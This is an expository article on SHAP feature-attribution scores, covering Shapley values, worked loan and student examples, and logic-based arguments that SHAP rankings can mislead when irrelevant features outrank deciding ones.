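# SHAP scores and misleading rankings of feature importance

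## How SHAP scores divide a prediction among features

SHAP scores divide a machine-learning model's prediction among the model's inputs. Researchers call each input, such as an applicant's income or a patient's age, a feature, and they call the set of input values behind one prediction an instance. If a bank's model puts one applicant's chance of repaying at 90% and the average applicant's at 70%, the scores split the 20-point difference among income, debts, age and the model's other features. The name stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint undertaking among its participants. Users of the SHAP software, which computes or estimates the scores, commonly list the features in order of score and read the list as a ranking of what mattered to the prediction.

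Some researchers dispute that reading. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue that even exact scores can mislead people because of the rule the calculation uses to assign a value to each set of features. Other critics point to correlated data, or to readers drawing conclusions that the scores cannot support. All of these arguments depend on details of the calculation.

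### The Shapley value

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a set of players and a characteristic function v, which gives a number to every set of players. The number v(S) is what the players in S can obtain together without the rest. For example, suppose two carpenters, Anna and Ben, earn 200 and 100 a day alone, but 400 together. One way to divide the 400 is to consider each order in which they could arrive at the workshop, and credit each carpenter with the increase in earnings when they arrive. If Anna arrives first, she brings 200 and Ben adds 200. If Ben arrives first, he brings 100 and Anna adds 300. Their Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 250 for Anna and 150 for Ben.

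With n players there are n! possible orders of arrival, and the Shapley value of player i is the average of what i adds over all of them. Many orders have the same players ahead of i, so the usual formula groups those orders together:

φ(i) = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The term in square brackets is what i adds to S. In the weight, |S|! counts the orders in which the members of S can arrive before i, and (n − |S| − 1)! counts the orders in which the remaining players can arrive after i. Dividing the product by n! gives the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For three players, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S containing one player, and 1/3 when S contains both other players.

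Shapley derived this rule from more basic conditions. In *A value for n-person games* he set down three axioms and showed that they determine the value uniquely. Later authors usually split them into four, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, do:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to what all of them obtain together.
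- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if one merges two games by summing what each set is worth in the first and in the second, every player's value in the merged game is the sum of that player's values in the two.

Shapley also listed the assumptions he took from earlier theory, including that the characteristic function v adequately represents the game. The axioms determine only how to divide the proceeds for a given v, not whether v represents the game well. With a different v, the same formula generally gives different values.

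### Turning a prediction into a game

To explain a prediction in this way, one treats the features as the players and the prediction as the proceeds. It is less obvious what a set of features should be worth, because most models need all of their inputs to produce any output at all. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's solution is to fix the features in S at the instance's values, let the remaining features run through all their possible values, and average the model's outputs. So v(S) is the output one should expect from knowing only the features in S. When S is empty, v(S) is the model's average output over all inputs, and when S contains every feature, v(S) is the prediction itself. A SHAP score is a feature's Shapley value in this game, and by efficiency the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. (A game in the strict sense must give the empty set zero, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko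 subtract the average output from every v(S). The formula uses only differences, and the subtraction changes no score.)

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which gave the scores their present name, defines v(S) as a conditional expectation, the model's expected output given the instance's values for the features in S. This agrees with the earlier definition when the features are independent and all their values are equally likely. The inputs used in the average are the reference data. Using different reference data, or filling in the features outside S differently, can produce different scores.

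Štrumbelj and Kononenko considered every set of features because earlier general-purpose methods, which hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed, could miss features that contribute to it. An OR expression, for example, is true if at least one of its parts is true. In "1 OR 1", hiding either value alone leaves the answer at 1, so these methods wrongly give both values a contribution of zero. When all sets are considered, the average output is 3/4 if neither value is known and 1 if either or both are known. Each value therefore adds 1/4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each scores 1/8. The number of sets doubles with every additional feature and passes a million at twenty features, so the SHAP tool often estimates the scores to save computing time.

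### A loan decision worked through

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant's income is sufficient and there is collateral or a guarantor (or both). The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Each of the three features is either yes or no, and all eight combinations are equally likely. Now consider an applicant who has all three and gets the loan. The characteristic function looks like this:

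| Features fixed at "yes" | Expected output | Why |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | three of the eight combinations lead to approval |
| income | 3/4 | approval unless collateral and guarantor are both missing |
| collateral | 1/2 | approval exactly when income is sufficient |
| guarantor | 1/2 | the same |
| income, collateral | 1 | approval is certain |
| income, guarantor | 1 | approval is certain |
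| collateral, guarantor | 1/2 | income still decides |
| all three | 1 | the prediction itself |

For the score of income, one compares each set that lacks income with the same set after income joins it:

| Features already fixed | Without income | With income | Increase | Weight | Increase × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| collateral | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
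| guarantor | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| collateral, guarantor | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The last column adds up to 11/24, which is income's score. Collateral adds 1/8 when nothing is fixed (weight 1/3), 1/4 when only income is fixed (weight 1/6), and nothing once the guarantor is fixed, so its score is 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12. The guarantor also scores 1/12 because it has the same role in the rule. The three scores add up to 15/24, or 5/8, which is the difference between the average output of 3/8 and the output of 1 for approval.

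Here the order looks sensible, because no applicant gets a loan without sufficient income, whereas collateral and a guarantor can stand in for each other. The sizes of the scores, though, depend on a convention about shared credit. Fixing income alone raises the expected output by 3/8 and fixing collateral alone raises it by 1/8, but fixing both raises it by 5/8. The extra 1/8 comes from the interaction between the two features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that the Shapley formula splits every such interaction equally among the features involved, and they defend the equal split by arguing that the interaction would not exist if any one of them were absent.

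### Signed, absolute and global rankings

A positive score means that the feature pushes the output up on average, and a negative score means that it pushes the output down. All three scores are positive for the approved applicant, so sorting them by signed value or by size gives the same ranking. The two rankings differ for an applicant with sufficient income but neither collateral nor guarantor. The model refuses this loan, so the scores have to add up to −3/8. The same procedure gives income +5/24 and gives collateral and guarantor −7/24 each. Income ranks first by signed value, as the only feature that pushed the output up, but last by absolute value.

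By default, the SHAP tool sorts features by absolute value, according to its reference page, and its bar chart shows the top ten. "Ranking" without further qualification means this order.

Both orders concern a single instance. A global ranking describes the model's behaviour over a whole data set. According to its documentation, SHAP's *bar plot* produces one by taking the mean of each feature's absolute scores over all the instances supplied. Over the eight possible loan applicants, that mean is 3/8 for income and 1/8 each for collateral and guarantor, so income ranks first globally even though it ranks last for the refused applicant just described. The global and individual rankings are both correct, but somebody who uses the global one to explain that applicant's refusal will get the explanation wrong.

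Every SHAP score measures a departure from an average. The simplest example is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For such a model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's score as its weight times the difference between the instance's value and the feature's average. An applicant whose income is exactly average therefore scores zero for income, however heavily the model weights that feature.

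### What the scores' authors claimed for them

The Shapley value came into data analysis as a way to compare the predictors in a whole regression model. Ordinary regression coefficients become unreliable when predictors are correlated, so Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, compared the predictors' importance by using the Shapley value to divide the model's overall fit among them. Other statisticians had done the same calculation a decade earlier without recognising it as the Shapley value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions of any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. Lundberg and Lee built on their work, as they acknowledge in an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016).

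According to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, the axioms make scores easier to compare across instances and models because the scores add up to a known total. Features with identical influence get equal scores, and a feature without influence gets zero. They argue that together these properties ensure that any effect a feature might have on the output shows up in its score. They interpret a larger contribution as a larger influence on the prediction, and its sign as the direction of that influence. They conclude that the theory guarantees scores that reveal the influence of feature values "no matter which concepts the classifier learns".

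Their evidence for this is part proof and part illustration. The experiments measure how quickly an approximation converges on the exact scores and how long it takes. They call usefulness more subjective and illustrate it with examples. A logistic regression that had failed to learn a pattern got scores close to zero, and a model that had found patterns in random data got scores that revealed them. Oncologists found explanations of breast-cancer predictions very useful. None of this evidence tests whether the scores rank features in the same order as an independent measure of influence would.

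A feature can affect the expected output and still have a SHAP score of zero. The null-player axiom guarantees a zero score for a feature that never changes the expected output, but the axioms do not imply the converse, that a feature with a zero score has no effect. The score is a weighted average of the changes in expected output when the feature joins different sets of features, and increases for some sets can cancel decreases for others.

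Lundberg and Lee propose SHAP values "as a unified measure of feature importance" because, they write, only Shapley values have three properties among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature. Local accuracy requires the terms and the model's average output to add up to the prediction. Missingness gives no credit to a feature that is absent from the input. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features. They based the uniqueness claim on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Peyton Young, but declared one of its axioms, symmetry, redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), gives a counterexample and proves uniqueness with symmetry restored. The correction doesn't change the scores,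 which already satisfy symmetry.

The strongest claim about comparing features came a year later, when Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) wrote in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that SHAP values "are guaranteed to reflect the importance of the feature". They argue that features' scores can't be meaningfully compared without consistency. Their example is a small decision tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and roughly 0 for everyone else, so that the average is 20. A second tree adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, which makes cough matter more. Yet an older method, which follows only the order of the tree's branches, cuts cough's score from 40 to 25 because the second tree splits on cough first. The SHAP score of cough rises from 30 to 35, while that of fever stays at 30.

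That is an advantage over the older method. Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points of extra risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is what SHAP scores give. But the test was easy, because fever and cough play identical roles in that tree and symmetry alone determines the answer. It gives no information about cases where one feature has to rank above another.

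Consistency compares the same feature in two models. A ranking compares two features in the same model, and the Shapley formula guarantees less about that comparison. The score of feature i minus the score of feature j is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the sets S that contain neither feature. So if adding i to each of these sets gives at least as high a value as adding j, i scores at least as high as j. For the approved applicant, income beats collateral by 1/4 when the guarantor is unknown and by 1/2 when the guarantor is fixed. The average of the two, 3/8, is the gap between their scores of 11/24 and 1/12. When i adds more to some sets and j adds more to others, the order of their scores depends on the weighted average. The guarantee also covers only signed scores, while the SHAP tool sorts by absolute value by default. The values v are expected outputs, so the top-ranked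 feature is the one that moved an average the furthest, which may not be what a reader means by importance.

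## When a feature is relevant to a prediction

A refused applicant is more likely to ask which facts settled the refusal, and which would have to change to reverse it, than how far each feature moved an average. Logic gives exact answers to the first two questions, and Létoffé and colleagues judge SHAP scores against those answers.

### Two kinds of explanation

Take a classifier, and write κ(x) for the class it gives to an input x. The instance is v, and v_i is its value for feature i. A set X of features is sufficient for the prediction if

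for every input x: if x_i = v_i for every i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A set of features is sufficient if, once those features have the instance's values, no values of the other features can change the class. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, treat it as the answer to a "Why?" question and read it as a rule that if these features have these values, then the model predicts this class.

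Contrastive explanations answer the question "Why not some other prediction?". A set Y of features can change the prediction if

there is an input x with x_i = v_i for every i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A contrastive explanation is a set that can change the prediction, but no longer can if one drops any of its members.

The bank's rule approves applicants who have sufficient income and either collateral or a guarantor. For an applicant who has all three, income and collateral together guarantee approval, and so do income and a guarantor. No single feature guarantees it, so the abductive explanations are {income, collateral} and {income, guarantor}. The model would refuse the same applicant if income alone changed, or if collateral and guarantor both disappeared, so the contrastive explanations are {income} and {collateral, guarantor}. Explanations of one prediction can differ in size, but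 each is minimal because removing any feature from it would leave a set that is no longer an explanation.

Each family of explanations determines the other. A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of every set in the family, and it is minimal if none of its members can be dropped. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. The result builds on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. If a sufficient set X contained no feature from some contrastive explanation Y, one could change the prediction by changing only features in Y while X stayed fixed, so X would not be sufficient. Conversely, if X contains a member of every contrastive explanation, the features outside X do not include a complete one, so changing them cannot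 alter the prediction. For the approved applicant, the contrastive explanations are {income} and {collateral, guarantor}, so a minimal hitting set contains income and either collateral or guarantor, which gives the two abductive explanations.

### Relevant, irrelevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, irrelevant if it belongs to none, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. The terms come from work in logic on abduction, or reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) defines relevant and necessary hypotheses in the same way.

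Because of the duality, a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes, so either kind of explanation is enough to determine relevance. Equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when some set of other features does not guarantee the prediction alone but does once the feature is added. Necessity is simpler to test, because a feature is necessary if and only if changing it alone can change the prediction, as Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) prove in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*. For the approved applicant, all three features are relevant, but only income is necessary.

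Refused applicants can differ in which features are relevant:

| Income, collateral, guarantor | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | SHAP scores, same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, yes, yes | {income} | {income} | −11/24, 1/24, 1/24 |
| yes, no, no | {collateral, guarantor} | {collateral}, {guarantor} | 5/24, −7/24, −7/24 |
| no, no, no | {income}, {collateral, guarantor} | {income, collateral}, {income, guarantor} | −5/24, −1/12, −1/12 |

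The first applicant has collateral and a guarantor but not enough income. Insufficient income guarantees refusal, and sufficient income would bring approval, so {income} is the only explanation of either kind. Collateral and guarantor are irrelevant, yet each scores 1/24. Collateral adds 1/8 to the expected output when nothing else is fixed, as it does for the approved applicant, but for this applicant it changes nothing once another feature is fixed. Relevance depends only on whether a feature can complete a guarantee of the prediction.

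The ranking for this applicant still looks sensible, with income far ahead of the two irrelevant features. Létoffé and colleagues would nevertheless count the scores as misleading in their narrow sense of the word, which requires a score of zero for every irrelevant feature and for no others. (Whether that is the right requirement is open to dispute.)

The second applicant has enough income but no collateral or guarantor. Income is irrelevant to this refusal, because a sufficient income cannot help to guarantee a refusal, but its score of 5/24 is almost as large in absolute value as the scores of collateral and guarantor, whose absence guarantees the refusal. The third applicant has too little income, no collateral and no guarantor. All three features are relevant and none is necessary, since changing any one alone would leave the refusal in place.

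### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an altered input, usually very close to the original, that changes a model's prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva measure closeness by counting the features that differ (the Hamming distance), and they assume that features take discrete values. They prove that if a set of changes alters the prediction and includes an irrelevant feature, some of the other changes are enough to alter it. A feature therefore belongs to some minimal set of prediction-altering changes exactly when it is relevant. Someone trying to turn the first refusal in the table into an approval would never need to change collateral or guarantor.

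"Minimal" again has to mean that every member of the set is needed. If it meant the fewest changes possible, changing income would be the only minimal way to turn the applicant's approval into a refusal, and collateral would never appear even though it is relevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva present the result as further support for their case against SHAP scores. It is hardly independent evidence, because a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction is a contrastive explanation by definition. But it does put relevance into terms that machine-learning researchers already use. Much of the concern about adversarial examples involves tiny changes, such as faint noise added to an image. Huang and Marques-Silva, however, place no limit on how much a feature may change, so multiplying an applicant's income by ten counts as one change.

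### Predictions that are numbers

When a model outputs a number, such as a chance of repayment, almost any change to the input may change the output slightly. Létoffé and colleagues therefore introduce a threshold δ and treat two outputs as the same if they differ by at most δ. The definitions above then use the condition |π(x) − π(v)| ≤ δ instead of κ(x) = κ(v), where π is the model's numerical output.

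The choice of δ can decide which features are relevant. Suppose a model starts from a 50% chance of repayment and adds 30 points for sufficient income, 10 for collateral and 2 for a guarantor, so that an applicant with all three gets 92%. The contrastive explanations of that prediction are:

| Threshold δ | Contrastive explanations | Is the guarantor relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | {income}, {collateral}, {guarantor} | yes |
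| 5 points | {income}, {collateral} | no |
| 11 points | {income}, {collateral, guarantor} | yes |
| 15 points | {income} | no |

With a threshold of 11 points, losing the guarantor matters only in combination with losing the collateral, because losing both lowers the prediction by 12 points. So raising the threshold can make an irrelevant feature relevant again. Anyone who uses relevance to judge a ranking of features for a numerical prediction first has to justify the choice of the threshold δ.

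### What relevance leaves out

A feature is either relevant to a prediction or not. Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that many features can be relevant at once, so the notion may be too weak to rank them. All three features are relevant for the approved applicant, so a ranking that put the guarantor above income would not conflict with relevance. A ranking conflicts with relevance only if it places an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and scores conflict with it only if they give zero to a relevant feature or a nonzero value to an irrelevant one.

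The definitions also cover every possible input, however improbable. Suppose that in practice every applicant with sufficient income also has collateral or a guarantor. Income alone would then determine every approval the bank makes. Collateral and guarantor would still be relevant to these approvals, because the model would refuse an applicant with sufficient income but neither of the two, even though no such applicant exists. One response is to require only that the prediction hold with at least a chosen probability when the features in the set are fixed. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies this relaxation.

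### The cost of deciding relevance

Finding a single abductive explanation is comparatively easy. The procedure fixes all the features at the instance's values, then frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if freeing it breaks the guarantee. The features still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) observe in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that this works because fixing more features never destroys a guarantee, so there is no need to examine every subset.

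However, that explanation may not contain the feature in question. To show that a feature is irrelevant, one has to rule out every abductive explanation that might contain it, and the number of these can grow exponentially. To test whether a feature is necessary, one only has to check whether fixing every other feature guarantees the prediction. If the feature has few possible values, one can do this by running the model once for each value, even when the model is a neural network.

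For decision trees, one can also determine relevance efficiently. Each path to a different prediction gives a set of features that would have to change for the input to follow it. The minimal sets among these are the contrastive explanations, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that one can compute all of them in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extend the earlier results on relevance to trees with numerical features. Their bound on the running time is proportional to the number of features times the square of the number of nodes in the tree.

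The table combines their results with those of Huang and colleagues and with Marques-Silva's (2026) survey of progress on single explanations in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time solution, and the class Σ₂ᵖ also contains problems thought to be harder.

| Model family | Finding one abductive explanation | Deciding relevance |
|---|---|---|
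| Decision trees | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifiers (raising a feature never lowers the class) | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Decision diagrams that test each feature at most once per path | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| The same, with one fixed order of tests | polynomial time | open in 2025 |
| Random forests and boosted trees (many trees combined) | hard in theory, efficient in practice | in Σ₂ᵖ |
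| Neural networks | hard, with some success in practice | in Σ₂ᵖ |

An NP-complete problem can still be solvable for the models people use. For monotonic classifiers, Huang and colleagues use a solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying logical conditions, to find candidate sets that contain the feature in question. To test a candidate, they run the model with all the free features at their lowest values and again at their highest. If the two predictions agree, the set is sufficient. They then free the feature in question as well and repeat the two runs. If the predictions now differ, the feature is relevant. If the set is not sufficient, or the predictions still agree, the solver excludes that set and tries another. Huang and colleagues report that their algorithms scaled well in their experiments.

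Most recent progress on larger models concerns finding one explanation at a time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how to translate random forests and boosted trees into logical problems that solvers handle efficiently. For neural networks, *FAME* (2026) still classes the task as computationally hard, and speeds it up with graphics processors and faster, incomplete checks. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims to explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle. A single explanation shows that the features in it are relevant, but it does not determine whether the other features are.

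Checking relevance takes less computation if "every possible input" in the definitions is replaced with "every input in a sample", such as the training data. For each sampled input with a different prediction, one lists the features in which it differs from the instance, then keeps the minimal lists. These are the contrastive explanations relative to the sample. There are never more of them than sampled inputs, so relevance can be decided in polynomial time for any model. However, the explanations are guaranteed only for the sample, so a feature that is relevant relative to the sample may be irrelevant over all inputs. Marques-Silva gives an example with four yes-or-no features, in which the instance is 1111 with prediction 1. The sample also contains 1000 and 1100 with prediction 1, and 0000, 0010, 0011 and 0110 with prediction 0. The contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 4}, so features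 1, 2 and 4 all count as relevant. Yet the same data would fit a model that outputs feature 1, and for that model features 2 and 4 are irrelevant. They look relevant because the sample does not include 0111, the input that differs from the instance in feature 1 alone.

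## Models in which the deciding feature scores zero

For the refused applicant who had collateral and a guarantor but too little income, the one relevant feature scored eleven times as much, in absolute value, as either irrelevant one. Some models reverse that order. A single feature guarantees the prediction but has a SHAP score of exactly zero, and all the credit goes to features that have no bearing on the prediction. The simplest of these models are small enough to check by hand.

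### A tree with two features

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a regression tree (a tree of tests that ends in numbers) with two yes-or-no features. The number *a* can be anything except zero.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6a |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2a |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a = 1/4, for example, the outputs are −1/2, 3/2, 1 and 1. The instance is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1. The output is 1 exactly when x1 is 1, whatever the value of x2. So {x1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, and x2 is irrelevant.

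The characteristic function needs four averages, with all four inputs equally likely:

| Features fixed at 1 | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 1 − a |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 + a |
| both | 1 |

The two features can be fixed in either order. Fixing x1 first raises the expected output by a, from 1 − a to 1. Fixing it second lowers the expected output by a, from 1 + a to 1. Its score is the average of these changes, a/2 − a/2 = 0. Fixing x2 adds 2a if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so x2 scores a, which is the whole difference between the prediction and the average output.

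The zero is a cancellation, and nobody could tell from the scores alone that the model uses x1 at all.

The multiples −6 and 2 make the cancellation exact. If the output instead differs from 1 by d at (0, 0) and by e at (0, 1), the same calculation gives x1 a score of −(d + 3e)/8 and x2 a score of (e − d)/8. In the score of x1, e has three times the weight of d because (0, 1) has the same value of x2 as the instance, so its output enters both the average with x2 fixed and the average over all inputs. The score of x1 is zero only if d is exactly −3e, which is unlikely in a trained model. But x2 still wrongly outranks x1 whenever d and e have opposite signs and d is larger in size. For example, with d = −2 and e = 1, x1 scores −1/8 and x2 scores 3/8.

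Relevance again depends on the threshold δ. If a is positive, any δ smaller than 2a gives the result above. If δ is between 2a and 6a, the output at (0, 1) counts as unchanged, so fixing x2 alone guarantees the prediction and x2 becomes relevant. The only remaining fault is then the score of zero for x1.

A deciding feature, one that guarantees the prediction by itself, can score zero only if the model has outputs both above and below the prediction. Once the feature is fixed, the expected output equals the prediction, whichever other features are fixed with it. Its score is therefore the prediction minus a weighted average of v(S) over the sets S that lack the feature, and it is zero only when the two are equal. In the tree, that average is halfway between 1 − a and 1 + a, which is 1, the same as the prediction. If the prediction is the model's highest or lowest possible output, the deciding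 feature cannot score zero.

### One student and two trees

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, made their case with a decision tree of four yes-or-no features, one of which was irrelevant to the prediction. A later example has only three features and a story to go with them. A small college predicts how many extracurricular activities, from 0 to 7, each student will take up. The features are whether the student is an honours student, whether the household is urban, and whether the field of study is humanities, arts or sciences. The instance is an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, and the prediction is one activity. Two decision trees both make this prediction:

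| Student | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Honours, any household and field | 1 | 1 |
| Not honours, arts, urban | 7 | 3 |
| Not honours, arts, not urban | 4 | 2 |
| Not honours, humanities or sciences | 0 | 0 |

In both trees honours status alone decides whether the prediction is 1, so household and field are irrelevant for this student. The outputs are counts of activities, which one can sensibly average. (Averaging becomes more doubtful when the numbers are only labels for classes.)

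The twelve combinations of features are equally likely. To find the score of honours status, one needs the expected output for each set of features that leaves it out:

| Features fixed | Weight | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 17/12 | 11/12 |
| household | 1/6 | 5/3 | 1 |
| field | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| household and field | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the first tree the weighted average is 17/36 + 10/36 + 3/36 + 6/36 = 1. That equals the prediction, so honours status scores zero. For the second tree the average is 26/36, which leaves 10/36, or about 0.278, for honours status.

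The other two scores come from the same table. An urban household raises the expected output when nothing else is fixed, by 1/4 in the first tree and 1/12 in the second. It changes nothing once honours status or field is fixed, so its scores are a third of those increases. Studying sciences lowers the expected output, because it rules out the arts students with their high numbers. In the first tree it takes away 11/12 when nothing is fixed and 7/6 when only the household is, which gives −11/36 − 7/36 = −1/2. The results are:

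| Feature | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Honours status | 0 | 0.278 |
| Household | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Field of study | −0.5 | −0.222 |

Létoffé and colleagues set out the full calculation for the first tree in their 2026 overview. (One row there has 10/12 where the expected output should be 5/3, but the scores are right.)

In the first tree, field of study has the largest SHAP score by absolute value and honours status has the smallest. In the second, honours status has the largest. Yet the trees differ only in their outputs for arts students without honours, and this student is a science student with honours. At least two of her three features would have to change before the trees gave different outputs.

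One can follow the influence of those distant outputs exactly. Let p be the output for urban arts students without honours and q the output for those who are not urban, and leave everything else as it is. The scores are then:

- honours status: (18 − 2p − q)/36
- household: (p − q)/36
- field of study: −(2p + q)/36

Field of study outranks honours status whenever 2p + q is more than 9. If p and q are whole numbers from 0 to 7, that happens for 36 of the 64 possible pairs. Honours status scores exactly zero for only two pairs, (p, q) = (7, 4) and (6, 6). As with the smaller tree, an irrelevant feature ranks first much more often than the deciding feature scores exactly zero.

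The score of −0.5 for field of study correctly reflects that combinations of features with sciences have a lower average prediction than the rest. But a reader who used the ranking to explain this student's prediction would conclude that her field mattered most and her honours status not at all. If the student used it to find out what would change the prediction, she would look to two features that make no difference to it.

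### Continuous and smooth models

All the models so far jump between a few possible outputs, which many real models do not. Létoffé and colleagues expected the complaint that this made their examples artificial, and removed the jumps in stages.

Their first step is a model with a continuous range of outputs. Both features run from −1/2 to 3/2, the instance is (1, 1), and the output is

- x1, if x1 is at least 1/2
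- x2 + 1, if x1 is below 1/2 and x2 is at least 1/2
- x2 − 2, if both are below 1/2.

At x1 = 1 the output is 1 whatever x2 is. Half of all inputs fall under the first line, with an average output of 1, and a quarter fall under each of the others, with averages of 2 and −2, so the overall average is 1/2. If x2 is fixed at 1, the first two lines apply equally often and the average is 3/2. The four expected outputs are 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1, the same as for the two-feature tree with a = 1/2, so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1/2.

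This model still jumps where x1 crosses 1/2. The next example is Lipschitz-continuous, which means that there is a constant C such that the difference between two outputs is never more than C times the distance between the inputs. Researchers use such limits when they train neural networks to withstand adversarial examples, so one might hope that a model that obeys them would also get sensible scores. Both features now run from 0 to 2, and the instance is again (1, 1). The published formula has four cases, but all of them reduce to

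output = 1 + m × (x1 − 1),

where the slope m depends on the region. For positive a, the slopes are:

| | x2 up to 1 | x2 from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 up to 1 | 1 | 1 + 28a(x2 − 1) |
| x1 from 1 to 2 | 1 + 4a | 1 + 4a(2 − x2) |

(If a is negative, the two rows swap and |a| replaces a.) This form of the formula makes it obvious that the output is 1 whenever x1 = 1.

On average, x1 is 1/2 below 1 in the lower half of its range and 1/2 above 1 in the upper half. With x2 fixed at 1, the output's average departure from 1 is therefore half of −1/2 + (1 + 4a)/2, which is a. With neither feature fixed, the slopes averaged over x2 are 1 + 7a in the lower half and 1 + 3a in the upper half, so the average departure is half of −(1 + 7a)/2 + (1 + 3a)/2, which is −a. As before, the expected output is 1 − a with neither feature fixed, 1 with only x1 fixed, 1 + a with only x2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed.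 The SHAP score is therefore a for x2 and zero for x1.

The 2026 overview sets a to 1/4 in this example, but the expected outputs it gives (1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1) are those for a = 1/2. With a = 1/4, the expected outputs are 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, and x2 scores 1/4 instead of 1/2. Feature x1 scores zero in both cases.

The zero is weaker evidence against SHAP scores here than in the two-feature tree. The instance has the average value of x1, so x1 would score zero even in a model whose output is simply x1, as with the applicant of exactly average income. The new problem is that x2 gets a score of a even though it is irrelevant. The steepest slope is 1 + 28a, so the score of x2 is always less than 1/28 of that slope. Within this family, a strict Lipschitz limit therefore keeps the fault small but doesn't remove it.

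The last step is to remove the creases where the slope changes abruptly. Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to do it. In a narrow strip around each crease, they replace the function with polynomials that join up smoothly at the edges and leave the averages unchanged. They give the reasoning but do not write out the resulting model. A single polynomial on the same range gives an example that is easier to check:

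output = 1 + 3a(x1 − 1)² × (1 − 6(x2 − 1)²)

The average of (x − 1)² for x between 0 and 2 is 1/3. With x2 fixed at 1, the second bracket is 1 and the expected output is 1 + a. With nothing fixed, the second bracket averages −1 and the expected output is 1 − a. With x1 fixed at 1, the output is 1 whether or not x2 is fixed. These are the same four values as before, and this function is infinitely differentiable.

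### Yes-or-no models of any size

A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 always predicts its highest or lowest output, so its deciding feature never scores zero. Its scores can still have lesser faults. An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score or even rank first, and a relevant feature that does not decide the prediction on its own can score zero. Researchers had found such cases by searching all functions of up to four features, which left open whether they occur only in very small models.

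Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that an example of each fault can be built with as many features as one likes, although the number must be odd for some faults and even for others. They start from smaller functions and add a feature that works as a switch.

To give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, they use a switch feature to choose between a strict rule and a lenient one. The lenient rule outputs 1 whenever the strict rule does, and in some other cases too. Their smallest example is the bank's loan rule in another notation. The bank requires income and collateral from applicants without a guarantor, but only income from those with one. An applicant with a guarantor but neither sufficient income nor collateral is refused because both rules require income. The scores are −5/12 for income, −1/24 for collateral and 1/12 for the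 guarantor.

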